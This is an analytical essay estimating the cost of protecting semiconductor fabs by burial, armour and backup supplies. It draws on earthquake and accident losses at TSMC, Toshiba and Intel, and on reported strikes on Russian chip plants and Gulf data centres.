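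In a $25 billion fab with a construction share of 0.3, services cost about $5 billion and the rest of the building about $2.5 billion. The $2.5 billion covers the foundations, frame, walls and roof, as well as the cleanroom's floors and ceilings. The cleanroom's air system counts as part of services.

Burying the fab would raise the cost of the shell proportionally more than the cost of the services. A cavern is much more expensive than the frame and roof it replaces. A chiller or a water purifier costs the same underground, though its pipes and ducts may be longer and every opening to the surface needs a blast valve. Nobody seems to have published separate multipliers for the shell and services, so these are guesses. If the shell cost three times as much underground and the services 25 percent more, the total cost of the fab would rise by 25 percent, or about $6.3 billion. If the shell cost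 five times as much and the services 50 percent more, the total would rise by 50 percent, or $12.5 billion.

Excavation is cheap compared with the fab. Storage caverns in Norway cost $45 to $155 per cubic metre for the rock work alone, in 2004 dollars, so excavating 840,000 cubic metres at that price would cost $38 million to $130 million. Wide, dry halls cost more than oil stores, but even at ten times the top price, excavation would cost $1.3 billion, or about 5 percent of the price of the fab.

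If the multiplier were 3, the owner would therefore have to spend most of the extra $15 billion on things other than removing rock. Some would go to the building inside the cavern, the access tunnels, the blast doors and the smoke shafts. Some would go to slower work, since every worker, pipe and machine has to come in through a few openings. Spending $15 billion this way is possible but seems like a lot, which is a reason to expect a multiplier below 2 where the rock is good.

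### A check against nuclear power plants

In the 1970s, engineers worked out the cost of burying nuclear power plants. Like a fab, a nuclear plant needs expensive machinery and elaborate ventilation as well as a building. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Literature Survey of Underground Construction Methods for Application to Hardened Facilities* (1985) collects the results, and Branwen cites it to support his 25 percent figure.

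In one of these studies, a plant buried by cut-and-cover cost only 11 percent more than one on the surface, although direct construction cost 70 percent more. The formula then gives a construction share of 0.16. The true share must have been lower, because the 11 percent also included special ventilation equipment and a longer building time. The survey gives no separate figure for the share, so the example can't confirm the formula, but it shows that a large construction premium adds much less to the total cost when most of the budget goes to other things. A fab with the same 70 percent premium and a construction share of 0.3 would cost 21 percent more.

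Another study put the extra cost of a buried nuclear plant at 14 to 25 percent for cut-and-cover and 10 to 18 percent for a cavern in rock, and yet another gave about 25 percent for rock. These are premiums on the whole plant, so they are directly comparable with the percentages in the table. At a share of 0.3, they correspond to multipliers of about 1.3 to 1.8, which overlap with Balloch's 1.44 and 1.60 for factories. These were concept studies, and estimates for unbuilt projects tend to be low. Still, two groups of engineers working on different kinds of plant arrived at similar figures.

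### Armour or burial

If the owner only wanted to stop small drones and fragments, strengthening the shell of a surface fab would cost less than burying the fab, because armour leaves most of the services unchanged. Raising the cost of the $2.5 billion shell by half would add 5 percent to the price of the fab, and doubling it would add 10 percent.

Burying a building becomes cheaper than protecting it above ground as the expected blast gets stronger. The National Research Council made this point in general terms, and the US Army Corps of Engineers estimated the pressure at which the costs are equal. Its engineers used two computer programs to design the same small building, 52 metres long and 11 metres wide, once above ground and once buried with its roof level with the surface. They then priced both versions for a range of blast pressures. The costs were equal at about 35 pounds per square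 inch (roughly 2.4 atmospheres) above normal air pressure, and the buried version was cheaper at higher pressures.

In a separate study in the survey, the building had to meet a stricter standard, withstanding a direct hit by a 500-pound bomb, the crash of a Boeing 747 and a long blast of about 50 pounds per square inch. The site was flat with a high water table, like the coast near Houston. The surface and buried versions cost about the same. For a much greater threat, such as a nearby nuclear explosion, the Army's engineers considered surface construction totally infeasible.

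These results come from buildings with short spans. A fab's roof has to cross a wide hall, and the cost of strengthening a roof rises steeply with its span. Armour would therefore probably lose its advantage at a lower pressure than 35 pounds, although the buried fab would also need a stronger roof to carry the soil.

Digging down the first few tens of metres is fairly cheap. In a comparison of underground railway stations, one tunnelled 26 metres down cost about 25 percent more than a cut-and-cover station under 6 metres of earth, and 47 percent more than one under less than 2 metres. A bomb can penetrate 15 metres of soil, so a shallow fab would also need a thick concrete slab at the surface to set bombs off early. The slab would have to extend beyond the edges of the fab, because bombs arrive at an angle.

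Protection against the heaviest weapons needs far more rock. *Slowing Moore's Law* gives a depth of up to 2,000 feet, and *Advances in technology for the construction of deep-underground facilities*, the record of a workshop on deep construction, gives 2,000 to 3,000 feet (about 600 to 900 metres). Under a mountain whose sides slope at 30 degrees, a tunnel would reach 600 metres of cover about a kilometre in from the entrance. Four access tunnels of that length, each ten metres wide and ten high, would add 400,000 cubic metres to the excavation, about half the volume of the main hall. That is far too little extra digging to make the building cost 18 times as much.

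The greater difficulty is that the weight of the rock above grows with depth, which limits how wide a hall can safely be. No one has published a multiplier for a fab at that depth, so the row for a multiplier of 5 is only a rough guide to the cost of deep siting and could be too low.

### Power and water

The formula covers the fab itself but not the extra supplies it would need to keep running after an attack. Of these, power is the most expensive. Branwen estimated that an on-site power plant would cost $1 million to $7 million per megawatt in 2012 dollars, so a fab using 60 megawatts could generate its own power for at most $420 million. He did not think the money would be wasted, since a fab with its own plant buys less electricity.

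Fabs now use more power. According to Quartz, a large plant uses up to 100 megawatts, which would cost $100 million to $700 million at Branwen's prices. The newest fabs may use several times as much power. The 1.9 gigawatts planned for TSMC's Phoenix campus works out to about 300 megawatts for each of the six fabs Quartz lists there, which would cost $300 million to $2.2 billion. At the top of that range, power alone would cost more than the whole premium at a multiplier of 1.25.

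These prices are for power plants on the surface, where an attacker could reach them. Inside the mountain, a gas-fired plant would need a large supply of air and a way to remove its exhaust, and it would produce roughly as much heat as electricity. Cheyenne Mountain has six generators of about 1,700 kilowatts each, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen operate America's fortress*. Together they produce about 10 megawatts, a tenth of what Quartz's large fab needs, so the site is no guide to powering a fab underground. Owners might settle for enough power to shut the tools down safely and keep the cleanroom's air moving. This would cost much less, but production would stop until the grid came back.

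Storing water would be cheap by comparison. Quartz reports that an average fab uses 10 million gallons of ultra-pure water a day (about 38,000 cubic metres), and producing it takes 40 to 60 percent more raw water than that. A week's supply without recycling would be around 400,000 cubic metres. At the 2004 Norwegian price for complete storage caverns, including pumps and other equipment, storing that much would cost $60 million to $125 million.

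### Shock mounts

The formula also assumes that the tools cost the same in a protected fab. That may be wrong, because a blast that leaves a cavern intact can still shake everything in it. Behar reports that the buildings at Cheyenne Mountain stand on steel coils that absorb the shock of earthquakes and nuclear explosions.

A chipmaker could not simply copy the coils, because springs soft enough to absorb a large shock might let the floor sway when robots and machine parts move across it. The strictest vibration standard for fabs, according to Quartz, limits the floor's movement to 3.12 micrometres per second, and builders leave gaps between the floor under the sensitive tools and the rest of the building. The designers would need mounts that hold the floor still in normal use and give way only in a violent jolt. Ordinary fabs in earthquake zones already have a version of such mounts, and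 Hunt notes that this can be one of the slower and more expensive parts of building a fab.

If protection raised the cost of buying and installing tools by a fraction u, the total extra cost, as a fraction of the unprotected fab's cost, would be s × (m − 1) + (1 − s) × u. Because tools make up so much of the budget, even a small u is expensive. In the $25 billion fab, the tools cost $17.5 billion, so a 5 percent increase would add $875 million, nearly half of what a multiplier of 1.25 adds to the building.

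### Refitting and spare space

The formula gives only the cost of the first installation. Because large machines are hard to bring into a buried site, every later refit would cost more too.

The fab may also outgrow its cavern. BCG's figure of 5 to 15 percent more mask layers per generation compounds to 10 to 32 percent more after two generations. If floor area grew at the same rate, the owner of a surface fab could build an extension when needed, but the owner of a buried one would have to either dig the extra space at the start or excavate later beside working machines that cannot tolerate vibration. If the extra space raised building costs in proportion, a multiplier of 1.5 would become 1.65 to 2. At a construction share of 0.3, the extra cost would rise from 15 percent of the fab's price to between 20 and 30 percent.

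BCG says converting or extending an existing plant takes one to two years less than building on an empty site. A buried fab would lose much of that time saving.

### Suitable sites

Every cost estimate for building in rock depends on the owner finding a hillside of good rock near large supplies of power and water. The US Army Corps of Engineers describes the mountainsides that European armies tunnel into as relatively free of faults and not prone to flooding during construction. The rock is often strong enough that the tunnels need no lining.

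Most land is not like that. In soft, wet ground, tunnelling under compressed air to keep the water out may cost two or three times as much as cut-and-cover. On flat land with a high water table, the owner would have to use cut-and-cover, and also anchor the building, because groundwater can push an empty concrete box upwards.

Taiwan has mountains to tunnel into, but its earthquakes make tunnels more expensive to build. One study in the Army's survey found that designing a tunnel to withstand shaking at half the acceleration of gravity raised its construction cost by 35 percent. Applying that increase to a multiplier of 1.5 gives about 2. With Taiwan's lower construction share of 0.2, the extra cost of the fab rises from 10 percent to 20 percent. The real difference is smaller, because a surface fab in Taiwan also has to withstand earthquakes.

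The best rock may also be far from the people who know how to build fabs. BCG found that chipmakers save money by building next to their existing plants, and that very few companies can install a fab's gas systems to the required standard. The owner would have to pay for those companies' workers to move to the mountain for years, and the first project of its kind in a region usually takes longer. The cost of a year's delay to a chipmaker depends on chip prices at the time, and in 2026 it could easily exceed the cost of the tunnels.

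## What accidents and earthquakes show about a fab's tolerance

A roof that stops a bomb does little good if the machines under it no longer work. Nobody has published a blast test of a working fab, but earthquakes have shaken fabs, power cuts have stopped them, and in October 2026 an explosion closed one in Israel. The fabs' owners had to report their losses to investors, so there are figures for most of these events.

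### Vibration in normal running

Engineers rate cleanroom floors using the vibration criteria, a scale that Eric Ungar and Colin Gordon developed in the early 1980s. The loosest grade, VC-A, allows the floor to move at up to 50 micrometres per second. Each stricter grade halves the limit, down to 3.12 for VC-E, the standard that Quartz cites. The floor has to meet the limit in every narrow band of frequencies up to 80 cycles per second, so steady vibration from one pump can make it fail even if the floor is otherwise still. Most people notice vibration only at around 100 micrometres per second, so they would not feel a floor vibrating at 30 times the VC-E limit.

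Lithography machines are among the tools that need such floors. They sweep the mask and wafer through a narrow strip of light several times a second, and each layer has to line up with the one below to within a couple of nanometres. A floor that only just meets VC-E can sway by about 50 nanometres at ten cycles per second, which is about 25 times that tolerance. The machine's own mounts sense the movement and cancel most of it, and the limit on the floor keeps the movement small enough for them to handle.

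Building in deep rock would reduce vibration a little. Traffic and wind mostly make waves that travel along the surface and fade with depth, which is one reason physicists in Japan built their gravitational-wave detector, KAGRA, more than 200 metres underground. It is also why Brunson's optical plant did well in the Kansas City mines. But much of the vibration in a fab comes from its own pumps, fans and chillers, which would move underground with it, and hard rock carries vibration well. Chipmakers already meet the vibration limit on the surface with thick concrete floors, so a quiet cavern might let them use less concrete but would not improve the chips.

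### Taiwan's earthquakes

The criteria set the level at which a machine stops printing accurately. Two earthquakes in Taiwan showed that machines break at a much higher level.

On 3 April 2024 a magnitude 7.2 earthquake, Taiwan's largest in 25 years, shook the Hsinchu science park at level 5 on the local intensity scale. That level begins at a ground speed of about 15 centimetres per second, nearly 50,000 times the VC-E limit, though the ratio is rough because the limit is an average and the intensity scale uses the peak. TSMC (2024) reported that more than 70 percent of its tools had recovered within 10 hours, and more than 80 percent at newer plants such as Fab 18 in Tainan, where the shaking was weaker. All the tools had recovered by the end of the third day. The company found no damage to the structure or to critical tools, including its extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which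 print the finest layers and are the most expensive tools in a fab.

The power also stayed on. In the larger earthquake of September 1999, damage to the grid had cut off Hsinchu's fabs for days.

TSMC did have to scrap some partly processed wafers. It put its loss at about NT$3 billion (roughly US$90 million) after insurance, which reduced its gross margin for the quarter by half a percentage point. It expected to make up most of the lost production within the same quarter.

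The earthquake of 21 January 2025 was weaker, at magnitude 6.4, but its epicentre was in Chiayi, close to the Tainan fabs, and aftershocks continued through the Lunar New Year holiday. TSMC (2025) again reported no structural damage and said that power and water were working normally, but its loss after insurance was higher, at NT$5.3 billion (about US$160 million). TSMC and United Microelectronics, another Taiwanese chipmaker, evacuated their Tainan fabs and shut down equipment for inspection, according to TrendForce's *Initial Assessment Shows Minimal Impact on Taiwan's Tainan Wafer Fabs* (2025). Inspectors found debris inside the furnaces, each of which heats a hundred or more wafers at once in a quartz tube, so a few flakes can spoil a whole batch.

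Estimates of the wafers lost differ widely. Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers* gave a range of 10,000 to 20,000, less than a day's output for a company that processes about 37,000 a day. Unnamed supply-chain sources told the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times that Fab 18 had lost 25,000 to 30,000 and the older Fab 14 more than 30,000, according to TrendForce. Together, those losses would be about a day and a half of output. TSMC's stated loss is consistent with either estimate. It works out to about $8,000 per wafer for 20,000 wafers and under $3,000 for 60,000, and both are believable for half-finished wafers from a mix of old and new processes.

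Newer fabs seem to cope better with earthquakes. Fab 18 was fully working by 23 January, two days after the earthquake, while Fab 14 had no clear date for recovery. Fab 18 has a high earthquake rating, and TSMC says in its 2024 annual report that it now designs improved tool anchors and seismic isolation into new fabs. In a later earthquake, some older fabs in Hsinchu and central Taiwan reportedly lost quartz furnace tubes and wafers while the most advanced plants had no losses. This is weaker evidence because, as TrendForce noted, the advanced plants felt much less shaking.

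These results partly reduce the concern in *Slowing Moore's Law* that even a weakened shock wave might do disproportionate damage. Shaking far above the working limit ruined wafers and stopped production for days, but the critical machines survived. The annual report mentions damage to "plant facilities, machinery and equipment", so the earthquakes must have damaged some less critical facilities or equipment.

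### Shock from an explosion

An earthquake lasts for tens of seconds and consists mostly of slow swaying, while the ground shock from an explosion lasts a fraction of a second and vibrates much faster. The shock also fades quickly with distance. Quarry engineers use a rule that the peak ground speed falls by about two-thirds each time the distance doubles.

Quarry engineers commonly keep ground vibration at nearby houses below about 50 millimetres per second to avoid cracking the plaster. That is a third of the speed at which level 5 begins, but about 16,000 times the VC-E limit. An explosion too weak to damage nearby houses could therefore still interrupt a fab, and engineers would have to check the tools before restarting them.

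Earthquakes are a poor guide to the effects of a nearby explosion, because the force on a machine depends on how quickly the floor changes direction as well as on how fast it moves. A floor that sways once a second with a peak speed of 15 centimetres per second reaches about a tenth of the acceleration of gravity. If it vibrates 50 times a second at the same peak speed, it reaches nearly five times the acceleration of gravity, which might break stiff, brittle parts that survived the slow sway.

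The fast jolt moves the floor only about half a millimetre each way, compared with 24 millimetres for the slow sway, so a mount that gives by a few millimetres could absorb most of it. The rigid anchors that hold tools down in an earthquake instead pass a fast jolt straight into the machine. Taiwanese fabs have therefore paid for some of the shock protection that a hardened fab would need, but probably not all of it.

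A hall deep in rock also shakes less in an earthquake than a building above it, because waves reflecting off the surface roughly double the movement there and soft soil amplifies it further. A hundred metres of depth makes little difference to the slowest waves, because they are so long. Depth also helps protect the fab from an explosion on the surface by adding distance, although solid rock transmits shock better than loose soil does.

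### The Toshiba power cuts

Some of the largest losses came from events without any shaking. On 8 December 2010 the voltage dipped for about 0.07 seconds at a plant in Japan where Toshiba and SanDisk made flash memory, the kind that stores data in phones. The plant's backup batteries couldn't handle the dip, and the whole fab lost power. According to *Slowing Moore's Law*, Toshiba needed two days to resume full operation, and an analyst at the research firm iSuppli estimated the loss at 20 percent of the plant's output for the quarter and 7.5 percent of the world's.

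Two days is about 2 percent of a quarter, but if output fell by a fifth, the plant lost the equivalent of 18 days of production. Toshiba warned at the time that it might lose up to a fifth of two months' shipments, or at most 12 days' worth. Either way, most of the loss came from wafers already in the building. A wafer spends two or three months in a fab and goes through hundreds of steps, so thousands of wafers are inside tools at any moment. If the power fails, an etching step stops halfway or a furnace cools at the wrong time, and the owner may have to throw away months of work.

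In June 2019 a 13-minute power cut at a plant shared by Toshiba and Western Digital reduced the world's flash memory output for the quarter by an estimated 16 percent. That cut lasted about 11,000 times as long as the one in 2010 but reduced world output by only about twice as large a share. The length of an interruption seems to matter much less than whether the tools can keep running through it or stop cleanly.

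TSMC says in its annual report that power outages, dips and surges have interrupted its operations too. Fabs can also stop for reasons unrelated to their buildings or power supply, as TSMC's did in 2018 when malware infected its tools.

Backing up a whole fab's power is difficult. Branwen pointed out that a fab draws tens of megawatts, which is hard to cover with batteries, and that backup systems have caused failures by adding complexity. He also thought it unrealistic to expect chipmakers to spend millions on local power without a serious threat.

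### The explosion at Fab 28

In mid-October 2026 an explosion killed two workers and injured a third at Fab 28, Intel's plant in Kiryat Gat, Israel. Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, reported that the neck of a gas cylinder exploded while workers were unloading it from a truck. An early Tom's Hardware report, *Two killed, one seriously hurt in explosion at Intel's chip plant*, instead quotes the police commander at the scene, who said the blast happened during a transfer into the factory's tanks, after one truck had disconnected and another had connected. The fire involved nitrogen trifluoride, a toxic gas that chipmakers use to clean the inside of their tools. The gas does not burn, so it may not have caused the explosion.

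Intel had worried during the war that a missile from Iran or Gaza might hit the plant, but a delivery accident caused what Globes calls the worst documented damage to any Intel factory. The fab closed for about two weeks, and Intel planned to start increasing production again by 1 November. Its finance chief, David Zinsner, expected Intel to lose about $300 million of revenue in the fourth quarter and a similar amount in the first quarter of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Intel shares drop 21% on Israel factory blast, PC weakness*. Together, the expected losses come to more than $40 million for each day of the closure.

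The shutdown affects two quarters because the wafers Intel did not start in October would have become finished chips months later. At the end of October Intel was still sorting usable wafers from ruined ones. Its shares fell 21 percent after the announcement, but the company had also forecast weak personal computer sales, so the fall does not measure the damage from the blast.

Intel could not make up the loss elsewhere, even though several of its Arizona fabs can run the same kind of process. Tom's Hardware's *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown* (2026) explains that those fabs were already working to meet strong demand for server chips, which left them little spare capacity. Some may also have lacked approval to make the particular products, and moving production takes time and money.

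The explosion happened at the delivery point, so thicker cleanroom walls would probably have made little difference. Part of the two weeks presumably went to investigating the explosion and checking the gas system, which an owner would have to do however well the building held up.

### Backing up the supplies

A fab that survives an attack but loses its outside supplies is in much the same position as Toshiba's plant was in 2010, unless the owner has backups.

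Power is the easiest supply to price, though Branwen's range dates from 2012. By 2025, after data-centre builders had rushed to order turbines, a new gas-fired power station in the United States cost roughly $2 million to $2.5 million per megawatt. One of the newest fabs may need about 300 megawatts, which would cost $600 million to $750 million at that price. The owner would also want a spare generator to cover repairs, and four 100-megawatt units, any three of which could run the fab, would cost $800 million to $1 billion.

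Generators also take time to start, so the owner would need batteries to cover the gap. Large battery installations cost very roughly $125 to $250 per kilowatt-hour in 2025. Storing enough to run the fab for an hour, more than four times the length of the 2019 outage, would cost $40 million to $75 million, plus the cost of electronics that can deliver the power that fast.

Fuel for a month is cheap. At 300 megawatts the fab would use 216,000 megawatt-hours, which takes about 48 million litres of diesel if the generators turn 45 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity. That would cost $48 million at a dollar a litre. Storing the 48,000 cubic metres of fuel would cost another $7 million to $15 million at the 2004 Norwegian price for oil caverns. Altogether, a month of independence from the grid would cost about $1 billion, or 4 percent of the price of a $25 billion fab. Putting the generators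 inside the mountain would cost more.

Taiwan's own stocks would not last a month. The island has only about 11 days of liquefied natural gas and no strategic reserve of helium, according to VnEconomy, a Vietnamese business newspaper relaying a report by Nikkei Asia. On 8 April 2026, with fighting in the Middle East disrupting supplies, the Taiwan Semiconductor Industry Association called on the government to build strategic reserves of both. Its chairman, Cliff Hou, also a senior vice-president at TSMC, pointed to Japan and the United States as models and said members could manage in the short term on the stocks they already held. The association also supported restarting Taiwan's nuclear power stations, the first time the chip industry had done so. A reactor can run for a year or more on one load of fuel, so it would be much less exposed to a blockade than a gas plant.

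Helium is harder to replace than electricity. Chipmakers use it to cool wafers and find leaks, and it comes from a small number of natural gas fields. Liquid helium slowly boils away in its containers, so a long-term stock has to be kept as compressed gas, which takes up much more room. The United States stored its helium reserve for decades in a natural rock formation in Texas. Chipmakers rarely publish how much helium a fab uses, which makes it hard to estimate what a stock would cost.

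Other gases are easier to supply, because a fab with enough electricity can separate nitrogen from the air and make hydrogen from water. On-site power would therefore secure those as well. The light-sensitive coatings used in lithography are harder to stockpile because they expire within months, so the owner would have to keep replacing them.

Some stocks are also dangerous to keep. Silane, a common chipmaking gas, can catch fire on contact with air. The owner of a buried fab would have to store such gases in separate chambers, far enough from the cleanroom that an accident like the one in Kiryat Gat could not reach it.

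A single supplier can affect many fabs at once. In July 1993, an explosion at a Sumitomo Chemical factory in Niihama, Japan, stopped production of most of the world's supply of a resin used in packaging memory chips. *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes press reports that put the lost share at 60 percent and at more than 90 percent. Within about four weeks, the open-market price of memory rose from $39 to $89 per megabyte. Large buyers with long-term contracts paid an average of $55 for chips that had cost them $37 in May. Manufacturers found plenty of substitutes for the resin within a week, so panic buying caused much of the rise, and memory chips were already in short supply before the explosion. A fab cut off from the outside world could not look for substitutes.

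Spare parts and skilled people are the last items. Most tools come from a handful of foreign companies, whose engineers help to maintain them. After the April 2024 earthquake, lithography machines took longer to recalibrate than other equipment because the work needed the suppliers and their instruments, according to industry insiders cited in Wccftech's *TSMC Keeps 2024 Revenue Guidance Unchanged After Taiwan Earthquake* (2024). Spare parts worth 2 percent of the price of the tools would cost $350 million in a $25 billion fab, though 2 percent is only a guess at what a fab would need for a few months.

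Those parts, a week's water and a month's power would together cost about $1.5 billion, or 6 percent of the price of the fab. That is nearly as much as a construction multiplier of 1.25 would add to the cost of a fab in a Western country. The true figure is higher because this one leaves out helium, chemicals and housing for the staff.

### Recovery in peacetime

An attack could do far more damage than any of these events. The earthquakes left the buildings and critical tools intact, so TSMC's three-day recovery shows how long it takes to inspect, clean and restart a fab, not how long it would take to repair one with a hole in the cleanroom roof.

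The 2011 floods in Thailand are a better guide to serious damage, although they hit hard-drive factories, which are simpler than fabs. The flooded area was the hub for a quarter of the world's hard-drive manufacturing. Western Digital restarted one flooded plant in December, but others were not due back until March 2012, and drive shipments did not recover until September 2012. Prices took longer to recover. Backblaze, a company that stores customers' backups, paid 4 cents per gigabyte in September 2011 and did not see that price again until September 2013. Mergers between drive makers were also reducing competition, so the floods were not the only reason prices stayed high.

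All of these recoveries took place in peacetime. Unlike an aftershock, an attacker can target repair crews, and a fab under repeated attack might never get the three quiet days that TSMC needed. Insurers paid part of TSMC's losses, but ordinary property policies usually exclude war. TSMC credited its suppliers as well as its own staff with the quick recovery in 2024, when foreign engineers could fly in freely. In a war, airports might close and the engineers' governments might tell them to leave.

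## What attacks on chip plants, data centres and buried sites show

Since 2023, Ukraine has repeatedly attacked Russian plants that make chips and other electronic parts. The wars with Iran in 2025 and 2026 included strikes on data centres and on factories and laboratories inside mountains.

None of the targets was a leading-edge fab, and most of the reports come from one side. Ukrainian outlets have reason to overstate the damage in Russia, and Russian officials to understate it. Satellite pictures are the best independent check, although they show roofs, not the machines underneath.

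### Drones at Kremniy El

Kremniy El, in Bryansk, was Russia's second-largest maker of microelectronics for the military. *Ukraine Strikes the “Brain” of Russian Missiles, Destroying Key Microchip Plant*, by the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, lists drone attacks on the plant in August and September 2023 and in October 2024, and reports that they disrupted work only temporarily.

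*Major Russian Microchip Factory Halts Production After Ukrainian Drone Strikes* (The Moscow Times, 2025) reports that six drones struck a plant in Russia's Bryansk region on the night of 24 January 2025, citing the plant's press service, which spoke to the state news agency TASS. The drones damaged part of the production area and a warehouse of finished products, and disrupted the power supply and the assembly lines. Nobody was hurt, but the plant stopped work. Russia's defence ministry said it had shot down 37 drones over the region that night, so the defenders may have stopped most of the attack and still lost the plant's output.

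Neither side said how long the stoppage lasted, but the plant evidently recovered. Apostrophe, a Ukrainian news site, later reported another drone attack, with two or three hits on a workshop. Kremniy El's workforce grew from 1,700 in 2024 to 1,800 in 2025, according to Frontliner's *Armed Forces of Ukraine strike Kremniy EL plant in Bryansk*.

### Cruise missiles at Kremniy El

On 10 March 2026 Ukrainian aircraft attacked the Kremniy El plant with Storm Shadows, British-French cruise missiles whose 450-kilogram warhead explodes inside a building instead of against its wall. The Insider's *Ukrainian missiles strike “critically important” Kremniy El microelectronics plant* counted about six earlier attacks since 2022.

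Accounts differ on the number of missiles. *Sitrep for March 9-13, 2026* (2026), by Conflict Intelligence Team, a group of independent Russian investigators, cites sources who put it at eight to ten, and says that some missed the factory and killed four civilians nearby. UNITED24 Media reports seven hits on the main building. CyberBoroshno, a group of Ukrainian analysts who work from satellite pictures, counted at least five, and Ukraine's General Staff gave the same figure.

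The missiles hit building No. 4, the main production hall. It is about 140 metres on each side, according to Charter 97's *Defense Express* (2026), which relays a report by the Ukrainian defence site of that name. Its footprint is therefore about 19,600 square metres, roughly half the size of Blaschitz's cleanroom. CyberBoroshno's analysts saw extensive roof damage and thought the floors inside had probably suffered too. They concluded that the strike had almost completely destroyed the workshop and that the owner would probably have to rebuild it, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Missile Strike Destroys Main Production Facility at Kremniy El Plant*.

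Tsybulska, the founder of a Ukrainian campaign group, writes in the opinion piece *Ukraine used Storm Shadow to strike Russia's most irreplaceable weapons factory* that the fire covered about 1,400 square metres. That is only 7 percent of the factory's footprint, but blast, smoke and firefighters' water would have spread much further than the flames. A satellite picture cannot show how many machines survived under the rest of the roof.

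Other assessments are a little more cautious. Conflict Intelligence Team describes damage to one building, with visible holes. According to Tsybulska, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thought the damage would probably force Russia to take the plant out of service. Even the Ukrainian outlet Frontliner says only that the strike significantly reduced the plant's capacity.

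Bryansk's governor reported seven deaths. According to Frontliner, only one of the dead worked at the plant, but residents unofficially estimated that between 17 and 200 workers were killed. The missiles hit during a shift change, when many people were on site. Even 17 deaths would be a serious loss of skills for a plant of 1,800 people.

### Time to recover

Ukraine's General Staff estimated that Kremniy El would be out of action for at least six months, and Defense Express expected even a partial recovery to take years. In April, *Russian plant 'Kremniy El' still not resumed production after strike*, from Ukraine's state news agency Ukrinform, cited the Atesh partisan movement, which says it has agents at the site. According to Atesh, the agents reported that production was still halted and that the Russians were trying to restart it while filling in and disguising the impact marks.

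Ukraine's General Staff said on 7 July that drones had struck the plant again, though the Kyiv Independent could not verify this (Terajima, *2 defense industry enterprises hit in Russia's Bryansk Oblast*). If the claim is right, Ukraine's commanders thought something there was still worth hitting four months later, perhaps the repair work or a building that escaped damage in March. The evidence supports a stoppage of at least a month, and probably much longer, but does not establish that the plant has closed for good.

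Ukrainian cruise missiles hit a metal-stamping and electroplating shop at Russia's Votkinsk missile factory on the night of 20 February 2026. By November, nine months later, the factory's owner had demolished the shop and a satellite image showed a cleared site, according to UA.News' *In Russia, a factory workshop damaged by the Ukrainian Armed Forces*. Metal stamping doesn't need a cleanroom, so a chip plant with the same damage would probably not recover faster.

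### Voronezh and Oryol

Ukraine repeated the pattern at two other electronics plants in 2026. A missile strike on Voronezh on 22 June damaged at least two buildings at the Sborka semiconductor plant, according to Meduza's *Satellite images show damage at Russian factory that makes electronics* (2026). The evidence is better than usual because journalists at Schemes, Radio Free Europe's investigative project, had commercial satellite images from the next day. The regional governor also confirmed damage to production facilities, without naming the company, and reported five deaths.

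On 23 October missiles hit the Proton site in Oryol, where several related companies make LEDs, power semiconductors and other components. Photographs show that part of the upper floors, roof and facade of one production building collapsed, according to UA.News' *A workshop at the Proton plant in Orel was destroyed*. Defense Express thought the attack might have completely destroyed one of the site's three halls and might have involved at least five Storm Shadow missiles. The Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat reported that the governor confirmed a missile attack, a fire at an industrial site and three deaths but did not identify the plant.

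A second strike followed on the night of 7 November, reportedly with Ukrainian Neptune missiles. According to UA.News' *Satellite images have emerged showing a second strike on Proton*, analysts studying the images at first disagreed about which company's building had been hit, then concluded that it probably belonged to the power-semiconductor maker Proton-Elektrotex. Nobody has published a recovery date for either Oryol or Voronezh. Intel needed about two weeks to reopen Fab 28 after its accident in Israel, roughly the same as the gap between the Oryol strikes, so a fab with similar damage might have been just restarting when the second strike came.

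### How far the Russian cases apply to a leading-edge fab

Tsybulska writes that Kremniy El's regular products had features of 500 nanometres, a standard from the mid-1990s, and that some of its machines dated from Soviet times. The same five missiles would probably do more damage to leading-edge tools, which tolerate less dust than the Soviet machines did. Defense Express says the plant's most demanding work allowed 1,000 dust particles per cubic metre of air. Tsybulska gives a limit of 10 for the strictest cleanrooms, which is about 100 times cleaner if both figures count particles of the same size. Some of the Soviet machines might have run again after a cleaning that would not have saved a tool for 2-nanometre chips.

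Far more money is also at stake at an advanced plant. Kremniy El's annual output was worth 3.9 billion roubles, or $39.7 million, roughly what Intel expected to lose each day that Fab 28 was closed. One of the Russian plant's better machines, a German tool for printing circuit patterns, cost a little over $300,000. An extreme ultraviolet lithography machine costs several hundred times as much.

Recovery is harder to compare because Russia's difficulties were partly political. Sanctions stop Kremniy El from ordering Western replacements, and the makers of some of its Soviet machines no longer exist. TSMC could order new tools immediately, though it might wait a long time for delivery. The forecasts of "years" for Bryansk are therefore a poor guide to how long a leading-edge fab would take to recover. The earlier estimate of three to five years to replace one is a better guide because it is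 based on ordinary building times.

Tsybulska also cites a Radio Liberty report that a serious shock to the building would end cleanroom work even without a direct hit. That is doubtful as a general rule, since TSMC's fabs were running again within days of the Taiwanese earthquakes. A missile that explodes next to a fab produces a sharper jolt than an earthquake, along with fragments and a pressure wave, so the owner would certainly have to stop work and inspect. Recovery would then take days or months, depending on whether the walls had kept the blast out.

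The attacked plants' buildings are easier to compare with an advanced fab's than their machines are. Ordinary factory roofs in Bryansk and Oryol did not stop a cruise missile, and nothing about a fab's wide roof suggests it would do better.

### Data centres in the Gulf

At the start of March 2026, Iran responded to an American and Israeli attack with strikes across the Gulf, some of which damaged Amazon data centres. Amazon told customers that drones had directly hit two of its buildings in the United Arab Emirates, and that another had come down close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it. It reported structural damage, interrupted power, and water damage from firefighting, and advised customers to move their work to other regions.

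Amazon gave no full account of the repairs, so it is uncertain how long each building took to recover. A small warhead started a fire, and water then damaged equipment that the explosion had not touched. A cleanroom full of half-finished wafers would be at least as vulnerable to smoke and water as a hall of servers. Drone armour for a fab would therefore have to keep the explosion outside the building, because a drone that bursts just under the roof could still close the plant.

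John Bekisz, a security consultant whom Jones interviewed, said that missile protection had not been a top priority for data centres. Their owners had worried about car bombs and smuggled explosives, and had installed blast-proof windows, strong doors, fences and vehicle barriers. These protect the sides of a building at ground level, but the drones came from above.

Amazon's customers could copy their data to another country within hours. Chip buyers have no equivalent option, because a fab's half-finished wafers exist only in one place and its recipes take months to tune for another plant's tools.

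### Fabs behind air defences

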